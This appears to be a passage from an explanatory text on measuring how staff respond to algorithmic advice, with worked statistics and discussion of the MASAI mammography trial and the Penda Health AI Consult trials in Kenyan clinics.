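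A hospital could use the same method to test responses to wrong advice. It could place an old scan with a confirmed tumour among the day's new scans, have the software display "no abnormality", and record whether the radiologist reports the tumour. Other old scans with confirmed tumours should be shown without advice, so that the hospital can tell whether radiologists miss tumours because of the advice or because the tumours are hard to see. The best errors to use are ones the system made in shadow mode, since invented errors may be too easy to spot.

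The number of seeded cases needed depends on the expected catch rate *p* and the acceptable margin of error *d*:

*n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²*

Estimating a catch rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246 seeded cases. If one case in 200 is seeded, the hospital needs about 49,000 cases in total. Twenty radiologists each reading 40 scans a day would take about 62 working days to read them.

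Each radiologist would see only about 12 of the seeded scans, so the margin of error for any one person would be about 23 percentage points. The hospital could therefore use the result to describe the department, but not to fairly identify its weakest radiologist. To compare wrong advice with no advice, the hospital would need another 246 seeded scans shown without advice, and the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 percentage points.

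Staff may learn to recognise the test cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and the screeners considered about a third unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of images with a bag.

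If screeners catch 98% of the threats in unrealistic images, which make up 34% of the total, they need to catch only about 83% of those in realistic images to reach 88% overall. Riz à Porta and colleagues also expect the measured rate to overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher rates also do better on a certification test. They recommend projecting more threats into bags, or preparing and checking whole images in advance, although prepared images work only where the screener can't see the actual bag.

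Seeding also changes the work it measures. If a system normally errs once in 1,000 cases and the hospital seeds one error in every 200, staff will meet five seeded errors for each real one. They may become more alert, which is part of the purpose at airports. But the measured catch rate then applies to a department with seeding, and may fall if the seeding stops.

A hospital that adds invented test cases to live work needs safeguards. The software must cancel each test case as soon as someone decides on it, so that nobody phones a patient who doesn't exist. Test cases shouldn't delay urgent patients. Staff should know that test cases are used, but not when they will appear.

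Researchers cannot seed fake cases into some kinds of live work. A nurse would notice that a fake patient's bed was empty, and a fake emergency call could send an ambulance away from a real patient. In a military headquarters, a fake target could lead to a real strike. Researchers also may not replace correct advice about a real patient with wrong advice to see what happens.

### Choosing what to randomise

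Seeded cases measure how often staff catch errors, but not whether the advice improves the work as a whole. To measure that, researchers can provide the advice for a random selection of cases, people or places and compare their results with those of the rest.

In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised, case by case, whether a judge received a risk score for the arrested person before deciding on bail. In the preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. Differences between strict and lenient judges could not distort this comparison, because the same judge decided both groups of cases.

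Randomising by case gives misleading results if people learn from the advice. A judge may notice that defendants who have missed earlier court dates get high scores, and start treating such defendants more strictly even when no score appears. Decisions made with and without a score would then look alike, although the scores had changed both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to how effects can spread, and keeping the model version fixed during the trial.

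| What researchers randomise | Suitable when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Staff learn little from the advice that they could use elsewhere | Staff apply what they learned to cases without advice |
| Clinicians | Staff learn from the advice but decide alone | Colleagues share the advice, or two of them treat the same patient |
| Sites | Whole teams use the advice together | With few sites, the groups may differ by chance |
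| The order in which sites start | The organisation will introduce the system everywhere, in stages | Other changes happen during the introduction |

In a staged introduction, 12 clinics might draw lots for their start dates, with three starting every two months. Researchers compare clinics that have the system with those still waiting in the same month. If they only compared each clinic before and after it started, they might mistake the effect of the flu season ending for an effect of the software. Staging suits an organisation that can't supply every site at once. This was the case with the colonoscopy devices for veterans' hospitals, although the order there came from a single draw.

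Withholding advice from a control group is defensible while nobody knows whether the advice helps. If good evidence shows that a warning prevents deaths, a hospital that could give it to everyone shouldn't deny it to half its patients to estimate its effect more precisely.

### The cost of clustering

Randomising by clinician or site requires far more data than randomising by case. As with repeated responses in a simulation, each further decision by the same person adds less information than one by somebody new. If each clinician makes *m* decisions, and two decisions by the same clinician have a correlation of ρ, researchers must divide the number of decisions by

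*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Suppose 50 clinicians make 200 decisions each, with a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same clinician. Dividing the 10,000 decisions by 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95 gives an effective sample size of about 913 independent decisions. An analyst who ignored the correlation would report a margin of error about a third of the correct size.

Collecting more decisions from the same clinicians hardly helps. With 400 decisions each, the equivalent number of independent decisions rises from 913 to 955, and with 50 clinicians it can never exceed 1,000. Recruiting another 50 clinicians instead raises it from 913 to 1,826. Randomising by case avoids most of the loss from repeated decisions by the same clinician, because each clinician's general level of skill affects both groups equally.

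### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Even a well-randomised trial may lack outcomes for some decisions, such as refusals of bail. This is called the selective-labels problem because the outcome (the "label") is visible only for a selected group of cases.

Randomisation can solve part of the problem. Suppose judges decide on 1,000 defendants without a risk score and 1,000 with one.

| | Without score | With score |
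|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 260 |
| Released and arrested again | 105 | 110 |
| Released and not arrested | 595 | 630 |

Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble. But because researchers formed the groups at random, each should contain about the same number, *N*, of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges needlessly detained *N* − 595 people without the score and *N* − 630 with it. Whatever *N* is, the score therefore prevented about 35 needless detentions, but it also led to five more arrests.

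This assumes that the score affects defendants only by changing whether the judge releases them, and real results would also need margins of error. Several researchers from the Dane County trial later used this kind of reasoning and found no clear sign that the score made bail decisions more accurate.

Comparing decision-makers can also help estimate how risky it would be to release some detainees. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. One judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and the police rearrest 60 of them. Another releases 800 of 1,000, and the police rearrest 120. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the additional 200 people account for the additional 60 rearrests, a rate of 30%. This rate estimates the risk for defendants whom only the strict judge would detain, but not for those whom both would detain.

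A simpler remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that staff dismissed. For example, a welfare office can audit 200 claims that the system and the caseworker both cleared. But a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what they do, and a clinic can't perform biopsies on healthy women, so sometimes the only option is to follow everyone and wait for the outcomes.

### Mammography software, old and new

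A woman whose screening mammogram looks normal does not have a biopsy, so if the radiologist missed a cancer, it is found only when she develops symptoms or has another scan. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round, are the best available count of cancers that were missed or not yet detectable at screening.

The history of older cancer-detection software shows why researchers take the trouble to measure decisions in live operation. American regulators approved the software for mammography, and it cost an estimated $400 million or more a year. Kunar cites studies by Fenton and colleagues and by Lehman and colleagues that found it did little to improve cancer detection in practice. Kunar thinks one reason is that researchers had typically tested the software on sets containing far more cancers than a clinic would see. A live trial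 would have avoided this problem, but such trials can be slow. One comparing the software with a second human reader took more than seven years to collect its data.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer AI in ordinary screening. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with the AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

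The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening in 2021 and 2022.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
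| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the rate of interval cancers with AI-supported screening was at most 20% higher than with the standard method. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the counts, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cancers.

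The rise in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance, but what it means depends on what the additional cancers were. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, so AI found them earlier. Some might never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to determine how many belong in each group.

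There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without it, which suggests that some of the earlier detection was useful. Gommers and colleagues only describe this comparison and do not claim to have established a difference.

MASAI gives much better grounds for adopting AI than there ever were for adopting the older software, because it used real patients at the real base rate and followed them long enough for missed cancers to appear. Its result applies to the whole procedure, so a clinic that used the marks without the risk score, or that already had only one radiologist read each mammogram, could not expect the same saving in work. The trial also doesn't show how often radiologists followed a wrong mark or trusted a low risk score too much. The results came three years after the last woman joined, so a clinic buying the software now would probably get a different version.

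### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. A green tick means the tool found no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice the officer may open, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore it.

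*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a trial covering nearly 40,000 visits. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of visits.

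At first, the tool made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, although Penda's review found the warnings generally good. From March, Penda actively promoted the tool. Managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians using real cases in which a warning had helped. Each clinician also saw how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

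| Reduction in errors with AI | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

A laboratory session with an enthusiastic researcher beside the participant could therefore produce a forecast that is too high or too low, depending on how much encouragement staff get at work.

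But Penda didn't randomise the coaching. During the first month it also adjusted the prompts and fixed a slowdown that occurred when many clinicians used the tool at once, which pre-launch testing had not revealed. Better software, practice and coaching may all have contributed to the later effect. Korom and colleagues call that effect significantly greater, but for treatment errors their published ranges imply a difference of about 8 percentage points, plus or minus about 9, which could be due to chance.

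The physicians also judged notes, and better notes don't always mean better care. A clinician could clear some warnings by adding a sentence about the patient's history, and managers were watching the number of uncleared warnings. Language models' ratings of the same kind of notes showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already helped shape the notes. They also acknowledge that pairs of physicians agreed only fairly well about which notes contained errors.

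The improvement came with longer visits. The median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so a clinician seeing 30 patients would need about 100 more minutes. When Penda telephoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the other group. Chance could explain this gap too, and about 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

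Two deaths show how ethically difficult such a study can be. A young adult with chest pain died in the control group after the tool had logged several red warnings that the clinician couldn't see. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group during the first month, when the display was unreliable and the clinician may not have seen the warnings. Korom and colleagues considered both deaths potentially preventable. The control-group death shows why researchers need a plan for acting on hidden warnings, even when nobody yet knows whether the warnings improve care.

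*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that depends less on notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Clinic physicians assessed the plans without knowing which had been revised, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. Comparing two plans for the same patient removes differences between patients and between health workers. However, health workers may draft the first plan less carefully if they know feedback is coming. The design also can't compare patients' recovery under the two plans, because each patient receives only one treatment.

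### Did the Kenyan patients benefit?

A second Penda trial began in April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two physicians, who did not know which group the patient was in, then judged whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital transfers, missed diagnoses and deaths.

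Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The two comparisons can give opposite results because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another had 24 and 329. Suppose treatment fails for 1% of patients at an easy clinic and 4% at a hard one, and AI cuts both rates by a quarter. If the AI group has 1,000 patients at the easy clinic and 2,000 at the hard one, it will have about 68 failures. A control group with 2,000 patients at the easy clinic and 1,000 at the hard one will have 60. AI would look harmful overall even though it reduced the failure rate at both clinics.

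The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but a result that changes direction with the method of analysis needs caution. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds, although the AI group had eight more failures than the control group.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They assumed about 90 patients per clinician and a clustering divisor of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006 between outcomes for patients of the same clinician. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a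 meaningful difference, roughly 14 times as many as took part.

Clinicians with AI again wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times those of clinicians without it. The typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the large increase in time seen in the first study did not recur.

A panel of physicians also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians, who this time received no additional incentives to use the tool, followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was justified in only 28%. Under-reliance seems to have been a bigger problem than over-reliance, at least for red warnings. But the panel worked from records, and clinicians may have had good reasons that weren't in the notes.

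Several things could have hidden a benefit. Some clinicians in the control group may have used the tool in the earlier study and remembered what it taught them. A configuration error also gave some control-group clinicians access during the trial, affecting 45 patient visits. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, and Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might achieve more in clinics with weaker checks. According to a statement in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the findings still need evaluation in richer countries, where standards are already high.

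### Natural experiments

Researchers can't always randomise, because the system may already be in use everywhere or required by law. They can then look for a natural experiment, in which something other than the researchers changes the advice for reasons that have little to do with the cases.

Software faults can show how staff respond to wrong advice that no ethics committee would let researchers create, as the miscalculated scores did on the child abuse hotline. Comparing correctly and wrongly scored cases is fair only if the fault affected cases more or less at random, and on the hotline it did not.

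An outage removes the advice altogether. A hospital whose sepsis warnings fail for six hours on a Tuesday can compare the patients who arrived then with those who arrived during the same hours on other Tuesdays. But busy periods can cause outages, as the slow responses at Penda suggest, and patients may receive worse care on busy days even when the warnings work. Staff who suddenly lose advice they are used to may also work differently than if they had never had it.

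A third method is to compare patients just above and just below an alert threshold. Suppose a program calculates a risk between 0 and 1 and displays an alert at 0.60 or above. Patients who score 0.59 and 0.61 are almost equally ill, but only the second group triggers an alert. If doctors treat 30% of 500 patients just below the threshold and 42% of 500 just above it, the alert probably raised the treatment rate by about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Researchers should subtract the small rise they would expect from the difference in risk alone, which they can estimate from the trend on either side of the threshold.

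This method fails if staff can adjust the inputs to push a patient over the threshold, because the patients on the two sides then differ. It also can't isolate the alert's effect if another rule starts at the same score. On the hotline, the flag and the supervisor rule both started at a score of 18, so a jump there would reflect both. With only 20 possible scores, families at 17 and 18 may also differ noticeably in risk. Even a clean result applies only near the threshold. An alert may change many decisions about borderline patients but few about obviously ill patients, whom doctors would have treated anyway.
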